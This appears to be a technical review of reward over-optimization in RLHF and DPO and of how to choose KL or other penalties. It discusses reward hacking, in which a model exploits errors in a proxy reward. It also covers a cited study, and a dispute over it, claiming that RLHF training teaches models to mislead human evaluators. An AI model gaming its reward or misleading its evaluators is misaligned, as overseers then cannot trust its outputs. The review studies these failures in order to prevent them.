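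Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. The two formulas predict different rates of decline after the peak, so the DPO results leave it uncertain how much quality is lost by training past it. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the peak.

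Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how few of the possible answers preference data covers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and the data contain two labels, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between these two answers' probabilities, so it is lowest whenever they are equal. A model that gives the three answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same loss as one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. Training can therefore favour the third answer, which no rater has judged, without increasing the loss.

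Training can also stop well short of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used an online form of DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of answers and a judge model labels them. For creative writing, it tested KL coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002. The smallest gave the highest gold rating, peaking at 1,122 Elo points, compared with 357 for the largest. In the smoothed records, even that run had a KL divergence of only about 0.9 nats when its rating was highest, so the whole test may have covered only the rising part of the curve.

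The choice of judge also affected when quality peaked. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter language model peaked at about step 130, a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. The judge that was most accurate on human-written stories was not always the best to train with. Training with one version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time produced better writing than training with a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

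### How large a KL budget the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be safe to optimise further. Aouad and colleagues derive how much further. In their analysis, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the budget should grow like log M. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

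They assume that every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The model before preference training chooses among relevant answers without knowing their rewards. Under these assumptions, no training method can achieve more than

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two parts, one for each limit. The first uses a standard inequality about KL divergence. For any quantity f, the average of f after training is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) before training. Taking f as t × (reward − average reward), with t any positive number, gives

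t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest bound, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). This bound rises in proportion to d, as the best-of-N curve does at first.

The second part counts the answers that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about other answers, so those are average in expectation. Even a perfect ranking of the covered answers can only pick the best of roughly 2pM, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the average. Raising that maximum slightly takes many more answers, so the gain grows slowly with data.

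Aouad and colleagues also show that a carefully chosen dataset can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives the full ranking, and then select the best of a random group of up to e^K relevant answers. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit.

In practice, nobody knows p, so the result is more useful for adjusting a KL budget than for setting it initially. Doubling the number of comparisons supports about 0.7 nats more, and ten times as many support about 2.3 nats more. A team that found a peak at 8 nats with 30,000 comparisons could try about 10.3 nats with 300,000.

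The theory gives a ceiling on quality but does not predict a decline. If the reward model scored every answer at exactly its expected gold reward given the labels, a larger budget could never lower the average gold reward. But a real reward model overrates some answers, and strong training makes the language model produce those answers more often.

To test the prediction, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each reward model, they applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any N. They also tried reweighting the answers by exp(t × r), which approximates the exact solution for a given KL coefficient.

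For the smallest reward model with best-of-N, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and one based on log M explained 99.0%. Statistical tests could not separate the two. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger reward models, the tests favoured √log M when the labels were free of noise.

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6. The square root of log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55, or 40%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the measured gain may not rise by exactly 40%. Still, a team that buys more labels so it can train much harder will soon see very small returns.

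In the noisy runs, the random errors described earlier flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the √log M curve still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation for the two smaller reward models. These flips are most common when two answers have nearly equal gold rewards, so they do less damage than you might expect from the percentage. The proof also allows for these errors, because they average out when each answer is compared many times.

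The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model's weights. The largest N corresponds to about 8 nats, so the experiments could not detect a best-of-N peak beyond that. Aouad and colleagues propose testing training runs and human preferences next.

### What a gold reward leaves out

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the gold model both labeled the data and scored the results, so its preferences were correct by definition. Gold reward could fall only because the proxy failed to copy the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people want is a separate source of over-optimization, which their experiment does not capture. Aouad and colleagues' test with noisy labels does not capture it either, because the label errors are only random.

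A simple calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose answers vary in useful content x and padding z, which are independent and standard normal. Raters like padding, so they score an answer as x + 0.5z. Its real quality is x − 0.5z², because answers with unusually little or unusually much padding are worse. The reward model and the gold judge both match the raters' scores exactly.

In the exact solution at tilt t, the average of x rises to t and the average of z to 0.5t. The KL divergence is 0.625t², the gold reward rises by 1.25t, and real quality changes by t − 0.125t².

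| Tilt t | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward | Change in real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.0 | +2.0 (peak) |
| 6 | 22.5 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| 8 | 40 | 10.0 | 0 |

Real quality peaks at 10 nats, but the gold reward keeps rising and so shows no over-optimization. As a function of d, real quality follows the best-of-N formula exactly, with a = 1.26 and c = 0.2. Biased labels can therefore produce the same curve as reward model errors, and an experiment with a biased gold judge will detect only the errors.

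Such a judge will also tend to place the peak too late, because the extra credit for padding is still growing when real quality stops rising, which keeps the gold reward going up. More comparisons do not remove a bias, so a KL budget that grew with log M would eventually pass 10 nats in this example and start to reduce quality.

A judge that did not write the labels can detect biases it does not share with the raters. Rafailov and colleagues' use of GPT-4 is a partial check, but it cannot detect biases that AI judges and human raters share, such as a preference for lists.

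Raychev and colleagues' results show that a high gold rating can guarantee little about the stories. Their gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on stories and agreed with those votes 79% of the time. In one of their best-rated runs, with a 4-billion-parameter model and a judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the peak rating opened with the same line. The team also used a different, larger judge to compare stories from the two kinds of training that the gold judge had ranked. It chose the story from the higher-ranked kind in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance.

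A model can learn a simple bias even with a small KL budget. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length better predicted how much training changed its log probability when the model was smaller or the KL budget was smaller. They suggest that models with little capacity or a small KL budget rely more on simple features. If so, a model whose training stops well before the measured peak may already have learned much of the raters' preference for length.

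Measuring rater bias directly requires a standard of quality that does not depend on the raters' impressions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known answers. People had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program. After the models were trained on preference data, people accepted their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

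Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the size of the effect in ordinary preference training remains unknown.

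## Can an estimate of the bias be turned into a training setting?

To turn an estimate of rater bias into a training setting, a team needs other facts that preference data do not contain. The estimate shows how strongly the reward favours a feature such as length. To calculate a KL coefficient, the team must also know how much harm extra length does and how accurate the reward is in other respects.

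### A model with one bias

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how these quantities combine. Each answer has a quality q and an amount s of some feature that raters favour. The model rests on five assumptions:

- Among the reference model's answers, q and s each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- Quality and the feature are independent.
- The proxy reward is q + b × s, where b is the rater bias, with no other errors.
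- The bias is the same for every prompt.
- Training reaches the exact solution.

Multiplying a standard normal distribution by exp(t × q) moves its mean from 0 to t and leaves its shape unchanged. At tilt t, average quality is therefore t, the average amount of the feature is t × b, and the KL divergence is t² × (1 + b²)/2.

The best setting then depends on how the feature affects an answer's real value. If each unit of s lowers that value by c, training changes it by t × (1 − c × b). When c × b is below 1, more training is always better, and when it is above 1, any training makes the model worse. So the bias helps determine whether to train, but not when to stop. Even a harmless feature reduces the gain in quality at a fixed KL budget, because the model uses part of that budget on the feature. The reduction is 11% for a bias of 0.5 and 29% for a bias of 1.

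A stopping point appears when harm grows faster than the feature. Suppose the harm is (h/2) × s², as in the earlier padding example, where h was 1 and b was 0.5. Training raises the average of s² by t² × b², which gives

change in real value = t − h × b² × t²/2

This is highest when

t = 1/(h × b²)

and the gain there is 1/(2h × b²). The best KL coefficient is the inverse of this tilt, h × b². With h = 1, the results are as follows.

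| Bias b | Best KL coefficient | Best tilt | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 16 | 136 | 8 |

Halving the bias quadruples both the best tilt and the gain. The last row is unrealistic because the amount of preference data would limit the KL budget to far less than 136 nats.

### How accurate the inputs must be

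The formula squares the bias, so small errors in the estimate have large effects. A team that underestimates b by 30% will train at twice the best tilt and end up slightly worse off than without training. A team that overestimates b by 30% keeps 83% of the best gain. Assuming a larger bias is therefore safer when the estimate is uncertain.

The harm h has to be measured outside the preference data, for example with tests that have known answers at several lengths. If the true h is twice the assumed value, the harm again cancels the whole gain from training at the calculated tilt. The formula also assumes that the reference model already has the right amount of the feature on average. With h = 1 and b = 0.5, the best tilt rises from 4 to 6 if the ideal amount is one standard deviation above the reference model's average, and falls to 2 if it is one standard deviation below. The best tilt also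 depends on the reward's scale, and is σ²/(h × b²) if quality has a standard deviation of σ on that scale.

A team can also use the estimate to correct the reward, by subtracting the estimated bias times s before training. Only the error in the estimate then remains. If that error averages zero and has variance v, the expected change in real value is t − h × v × t²/2, and the best tilt is 1/(h × v). Without the subtraction, v adds to the squared bias, and the best tilt is 1/(h × (b² + v)), where b is now the estimated bias. For an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25, and h = 1, subtracting the estimated bias raises the best tilt from 3.2 to 16.

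A regression's standard error usually understates v because it leaves out the earlier problem that labels cannot distinguish a preference for length from a preference for useful information. Real features also tend to be correlated with quality, which violates the model's independence assumption.

### Stopping when the reward stops rising steeply

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that covers every reward error up to a given size. They represent a reward as a list of numbers, one for each action in each situation, and a model as a matching list of how often it takes each action, called its occupancy measure. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt, this is the probability of each answer. They measure the error by the angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward, ignoring differences that cannot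 affect training. When θ is 0°, the two rewards rank all models in the same order.

Suppose training moves the model from A to B. The rule is to stop at A if

(proxy reward of B − proxy reward of A) / (distance from A to B) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy reward vector)

The left side is the steepness of the climb, which is cos(φ) times the vector's length if the step makes an angle φ with the proxy reward. The true reward may point up to θ further from the step than the proxy reward does. The step could therefore lower the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is equivalent to cos(φ) < sin(θ).

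For example, a prompt might have three equally likely answers with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and −5. The steepest path first removes the third answer and leaves the others at 53% and 47%. After that, training can only move probability from the second answer to the first, and the reward rises at 11% of its original rate. The rule stops training there if θ is above 6.6°, because an error of that size could have reversed the order of the first two answers. The average proxy reward is then 2.53 out of a possible 3.

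Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent must cross. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of world. It lost this much because it guards against the worst reward within the angle, while most others would have kept rising. If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

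The rule gives a stopping point rather than a KL coefficient, and it requires the angle θ, which an estimate of rater bias does not provide. In the Gaussian model with a harmless feature, tan(θ) would equal the bias b if each answer were weighted by how often the reference model gives it, so a bias of 0.5 would mean an angle of 27°. But the theorem's angle weights every possible answer equally, including gibberish that no rater has seen. The paper suggests estimating θ from a trusted but expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement. It also notes that occupancy measures are hard to estimate in large environments, and the set of possible chatbot answers is far larger than any of the test environments.

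### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) judge a proxy only on behaviour that the reference model already shows. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward on that behaviour is r > 0. The proxy can be wrong by any amount on other behaviour. They define reward hacking as when training on the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference model's.

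They prove a lower limit on the improvement. With both gains in standard deviations of the reference model's rewards,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², averages (new probability / old probability) − 1 over the trained model's answers. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as 6.9 towards the KL divergence and 999 towards χ², so a χ² penalty is much harsher on answers the reference model almost never gave.

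Maximising this limit means subtracting λ × √χ² from the proxy reward, with

λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. In the Gaussian model with a harmless feature, r is 1/√(1 + b²), σ is √(1 + b²), and λ is exactly the size of the bias, b. In that case the estimate translates directly into a training setting, although the setting is a weight on √χ² and not a KL coefficient.

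The match depends on the feature being harmless and the reward having no other errors. With b = 0.5, adding the quadratic harm from before (h = 1) lowers r from 0.89 to 0.73 and raises λ from 0.5 to 0.76. A team would do better to measure r directly, by having trusted judges score a sample of the reference model's answers and comparing their scores with the proxy's. This measurement reflects every kind of error, so the team doesn't need a separate bias estimate. But if the judges share the raters' bias, the estimate of r will be too high and the penalty too small.

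The guarantee is also very conservative. In the same example, ordinary KL-penalised training is guaranteed to help only up to a tilt of about 1 (0.7 nats), while real value peaks at a tilt of 4 (10 nats).

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five settings, including RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They tried a range of coefficients for each penalty and reported the best.

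| RLHF training | True reward (median of five runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than choosing between the two. The advantage of χ² over KL was 0.13, half the standard deviation of the KL runs, though the χ² results were more consistent. The researchers picked each coefficient based on its result, so the experiment does not show how well the formula for λ would have set it.

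Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. For a proxy scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the objective is to maximise

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The penalty now excludes the part of the drift that the proxy gain explains. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − r²)/r, which is again b in the Gaussian model with a harmless feature. On the same scale, the weight in *Correlated Proxies* is b/√(1 + b²). The two weights are close when the bias is small (0.50 and 0.45 at b = 0.5) but far apart when it is large (2 and 0.89 at b = 2).

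Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This version best matches what teams know about rater bias, since they can list features such as length and agreement without being sure how much each should count. In Liu and colleagues' tests, both versions had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method. The team must still supply r, and a lower r gives more protection but means the model learns less from the proxy.

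### When no KL coefficient is safe

A KL penalty works only if very large reward errors are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They consider heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some model can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its true quality stays about the same as the reference model's.

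The proof makes a few extreme answers slightly more common by raising the share of answers with errors above a high threshold x to 1/x. The average reward rises by about 1 or more, since each of these answers scores more than x. The table shows the resulting divergence if the original share above x was 1/x³, including the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of 1 + χ².

| Threshold x | Share above x before | Share above x after | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence, order 2 (nats) |
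|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.013 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 9.2 |

With a normally distributed reward of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats. With a heavy-tailed reward, the required KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The average of exp(t × r) is also infinite at every positive tilt t, so the usual objective has no finite optimum, even with a very large KL coefficient. A controller that holds the KL divergence at a target would not solve the problem either, because the model could reach high rewards with little KL divergence.

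The opposite holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Quality, if unbounded, then rises without limit as the KL coefficient approaches zero. The Gaussian model with a harmless feature is an example. Quadratic harm breaks independence because the favoured feature affects both the error and quality, so light tails alone do not protect against rater bias. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a similar dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

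Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can stop stricter selection from improving the answers. In a variant of one of the paper's examples, scores have large random errors for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and no errors for better or worse answers. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores, and average quality never rises more than one standard deviation, however strict the selection.

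Real reward models seem to be light-tailed. The researchers used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama answers looked roughly normal, though one of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. Using the best one for 1% of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of possible texts, and later reward models could behave differently.

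An estimate of rater bias is not enough to rule out this failure, because it describes only an average tendency and a team needs to know about the most extreme errors. The remedy is to cap the reward, not to choose a KL coefficient. A cap makes heavy tails impossible, but the capped reward can still favour long answers, and the cap can remove real differences in quality.

Another option is to change the divergence. As the table shows, the Rényi cost rises with the threshold instead of vanishing. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the growth in reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In this family, the chance of a reward beyond x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^k), up to scale, and a smaller k means heavier tails. The highest of N rewards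 grows at most roughly as (log N)^(1/k). Going from N = 16 to N = 256 multiplies this bound by 1.4 for normal tails (k = 2) and by 4 for k = 0.5.

In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to fool the reward model, Rényi penalties kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. To calculate a budget from the theory, a team needs the tail exponent k. It can try to estimate k from reward scores, but not from a measured preference for length.

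### Reward errors on new answers

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how wrong the average reward can become as the model moves away from the answers on which developers trained the reward model. For rewards between 0 and 1,

error in average reward ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root mean squared error on the training answers)

Here χ² compares the trained model's prompts and answers with those in the reward model's training data. Drift can multiply the original error by at most the first factor. For best-of-N on the same prompts, that factor is N/√(2N − 1), or 2.9 at N = 16 and 11.3 at N = 256. If the original error is 0.1, the resulting error is at most 0.29 at N = 16 and 1.13 at N = 256. The limit at N = 256 is larger than the whole range of rewards, so it provides no guarantee.

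Stronger training also quickly removes the guarantee, because 1 + χ² is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the factor is at least 148, so there is no guarantee even if the original error is only 0.01.

Tang and colleagues note that preference labels do not normally reveal the original error, because it depends on the true reward. An estimate of the bias gives part of that error. In the Gaussian model, a harmless feature with bias b adds b² to the mean squared error, and unrelated errors add to that.

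The paper derives a clipping threshold rather than a KL coefficient. When teams estimate the KL penalty from samples, they often clip each answer's log probability ratio to keep rare extremes from destabilising training. The paper's recommended threshold depends on the number of samples, but not on rater bias. With 1,000 prompts, four answers each and 95% confidence, it would clip about 14% of the ratios, falling to about 4% with 10,000 prompts.

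A bound based on the size of the error also ignores where the error falls. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad answer that scores above the model's current average but below the best answer. Training eventually moves past the bad answer, but it can stall there for a long time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a tiny error can do great damage under full optimisation. In its example, the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards a goal. Reaching the goal earns far more, but a long unrewarded period follows, so a model that maximises average reward stays at the intermediate step forever.

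### Catastrophic outcomes and the right amount of pressure

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy reward in a complex environment. They compare it with an agent that acts without any knowledge of its environment or goal, which is useless but mostly harmless, and with a capable agent that has an arbitrary goal, which can do great damage. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of these two baseline agents.

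Training on a proxy that can be exploited is not necessarily harmful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that, under an established definition, a proxy counts as "hackable" if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, which leaves open whether training on it does good or harm.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy safe enough for full optimisation must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward. The minimum is

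(1/p) × KL(V, W)

where p is the greatest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. V is the safety threshold, and W is close to the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. KL(V, W) is the divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with those probabilities. If V is 0.5 and W is 0.01, this is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, and since a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, the team needs at least 2.3 million labels.

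The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, but reward models generalise across similar answers. The paper argues that generalisation would not help much if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. For ordinary chatbots, the size of p matters more than this assumption. If the outcome is only the text of an answer, the model can always produce it, so p is 1 and the minimum falls to 2.3 bits. The result is therefore relevant mainly to agents whose actions have long-term and uncertain consequences.

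The same paper shows that limited optimisation can still help. Its "Goldilocks' Law" uses an objective of reward minus a KL penalty. A tilt sets the optimisation pressure, and the best uninformed policies serve as the reference. If these policies differ in their true performance, then for any amount of information above zero, some proxy and some positive tilt give a better result than the reference.

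The proof shows that such a tilt exists but not how to calculate it, and it allows the proxy to be chosen for convenience. A team that already has a proxy can use a simpler test, based on the earlier rule for weak training. If the proxy and the true reward have a positive covariance among the reference model's answers, some small tilt will improve the true reward. The team can't establish that covariance from a bias estimate alone, so it would again need trusted scores for a sample of answers.

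## What happens to the best setting when feedback is less reliable?

The best KL coefficient is usually larger when feedback is less reliable. A poor reference model has the opposite effect, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model's mistakes. If the feedback is unreliable and the reference model is also poor, there may be no coefficient that works well.

### Three levels of feedback quality

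Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, varied feedback quality and the KL coefficient together. They needed tasks with known answers, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The experiment had four steps:

1. A small model learned from correct solutions to half of the problems, then wrote example answers to the other half. Many of these were wrong.
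2. The researchers fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's answers.
3. The larger model wrote several new answers to each problem, and a judge chose the better one in each pair.
4. The researchers trained the larger model on these choices with DPO, using a range of KL coefficients.

The experiment compared three sources of labels. The unreliable judge was a small model that had learned to tell correct solutions from weaker attempts. The "oracle" checked each answer against the known solution, so it always chose the better one. In the mixed condition, half the labels came from the unreliable judge and half from the oracle.

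With oracle labels, smaller KL coefficients consistently gave better results, and the models that moved furthest from their starting point improved most. As labels became less reliable, small coefficients did worse, and only a large enough coefficient gave any improvement. But the large coefficient also prevented the larger model from changing enough to correct the many mistakes it had learned from the example answers.

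More rounds of DPO did not help. When a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round to 34.1% after the fourth. These runs used only the 15% of labels in which the judge was most confident. Using all the labels gave about 32% after one round, so the choice of labels mattered more than the later rounds.

Ye and colleagues also tried IPO and two versions of DPO designed for randomly flipped labels. After four rounds, accuracy was between 33.9% and 35.3%, about the same as with ordinary DPO. They suggest that these methods failed because the small model's errors were systematic, not random.

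### Using comparisons to repair the example answers

The same team proposed using the judge's choices to improve the example answers instead. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has five steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not see, so that it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes.
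4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one. Replace the existing answer if the judge prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the examples.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the updated examples.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with the same unreliable judge. For comparison, it includes conservative DPO, one of the two DPO versions designed for flipped labels.

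| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Each round starts from the pretrained model, so no KL penalty keeps the result close to the first fine-tuned model and its errors. The refined models moved much further from that fine-tuned model than the DPO models did. The judge is still necessary, because replacing the same share of examples without using it lowered performance on every task.

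According to Ye and colleagues, the examples improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time, but the exact threshold depends on how good the existing answers are. Suppose we look only at pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, and the judge is equally accurate whichever one it is. The judge must then be right more often than the existing answer is. If the existing answer is correct in 40% of these pairs, the threshold is 40%, and if it is correct in 80%, the threshold rises to 80%. An unreliable judge therefore becomes less useful as the examples improve.

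The researchers repeated the experiment with workers under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model for two rounds with each method. DPO with a small KL coefficient improved quickly and then levelled off, while DPO with a large one improved slowly. Label refinement improved the model in both rounds.

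The human study's results most resembled the earlier ones with poor examples and reliable comparisons. Workers could apparently still compare answers well in under a minute, so the study provides little evidence about unreliable preference labels. GPT-4o scored the final models and may share some of the workers' biases.

Label refinement would not remove a rater bias. A judge that favours long answers would replace short examples with longer ones, and the next model would learn from them with no KL penalty to limit the effect.

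### Larger and smaller reward models

In an earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of the feedback by changing the size of the reward model. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same GPT-4 preference labels, then used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter language model against each, with KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.05.

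With the smaller reward model, average performance dropped sharply as the coefficient fell, and the team used 0.05. The larger reward model tolerated smaller coefficients, and the team used 0.0325. In the main results, the language model averaged 62.8 across all benchmarks with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller one. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

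Reward scale could explain part of this difference, because the team did not normalise the rewards. If the larger model's reward gaps were 35% smaller, 0.0325 would give the same tilt as 0.05 did for the smaller model. Ivison and colleagues say their PPO runs were robust to large differences in reward range, but do not report the scale of each reward model.

The choice of benchmark also affected which coefficient looked best. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the smallest coefficient, even though mathematics scores fell at that setting. GPT-4 had labelled the preference data and also judged this benchmark, so the stronger training at this setting moved the model towards GPT-4's preferences. The team used the length-corrected version of the benchmark, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result.

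Longer training had a similar effect. With the larger reward model, the team extended training from one pass through the prompts to three. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but performance on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, peaked after about 500 steps. GSM8K accuracy peaked after one pass, or about 950 steps. The team did not report results for longer training with the smaller reward model, so it is unclear whether less reliable feedback makes these scores peak earlier.

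### A model that judges its own answers

*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) tested a very weak judge. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranked its own answers to addition and subtraction problems that it had solved correctly in all eight attempts. Since every answer was correct, the judge could only compare qualities such as clarity and efficiency. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on its highest- and lowest-ranked answers and tested it on harder problems.

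| Training | KL coefficient β | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.63% | 51.5% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5.06% | 26% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 6.50% | 31% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 8.75% | 38% |
| DPO | 2 | 12.81% | 52% |
| DPO | 5 | 13.56% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | – | 14.62% | 51% |

With a coefficient of 0.1, a common choice for DPO, training halved the model's accuracy. The best coefficient was 5, the largest tested, so the true optimum could be higher. Even at 5, DPO gave fewer correct answers than plain fine-tuning. All five runs used the same learning rate and four passes through the data, so the experiment does not show whether a lower learning rate or fewer passes would have prevented the loss of accuracy at smaller coefficients.

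The small judge's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a 30-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.20, so the judge tended to rank answers higher when the larger model ranked them lower. The researchers trained on the GSM8K rankings with DPO and, separately, with a ranking method that has no KL penalty. The model's accuracy before training was 67.8%.

| Source of the ranking | Accuracy after DPO | Accuracy after the ranking method |
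|---|---|---|
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model itself | 69.3% | 55.4% |

Random rankings hardly changed the DPO result. With the ranking method, which had no KL penalty, the model's own rankings did much more damage than random ones, as you would expect if errors in a consistent direction add up. The missing penalty may not be the only reason the two methods differ, because the ranking method also learns from all eight answers, while DPO uses only the best and worst.

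### Why a more accurate judge can be worse for training

The KL sweep by Raychev and colleagues, described earlier, seems to contradict these results. The smallest coefficient, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating even though the judge was imperfect. Ratings did not always fall as the coefficient rose, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

Several differences could explain the result. The judge was trained on the gold model's labels, so its preferences resembled those that determined the final rating. It also compared each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs when the two verdicts cancelled out. Even the smallest coefficient produced little drift. The sweep used only one judge, so it does not show how the best coefficient changes with feedback quality.

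The study's other experiments show that a judge's accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a coefficient. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story agreed with the gold model more often, at every size, than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the verdict-only judge led to a higher peak rating, and the gap averaged 126 Elo points across all eight. Five of the eight gaps were too large to attribute to chance in the sampled comparisons.

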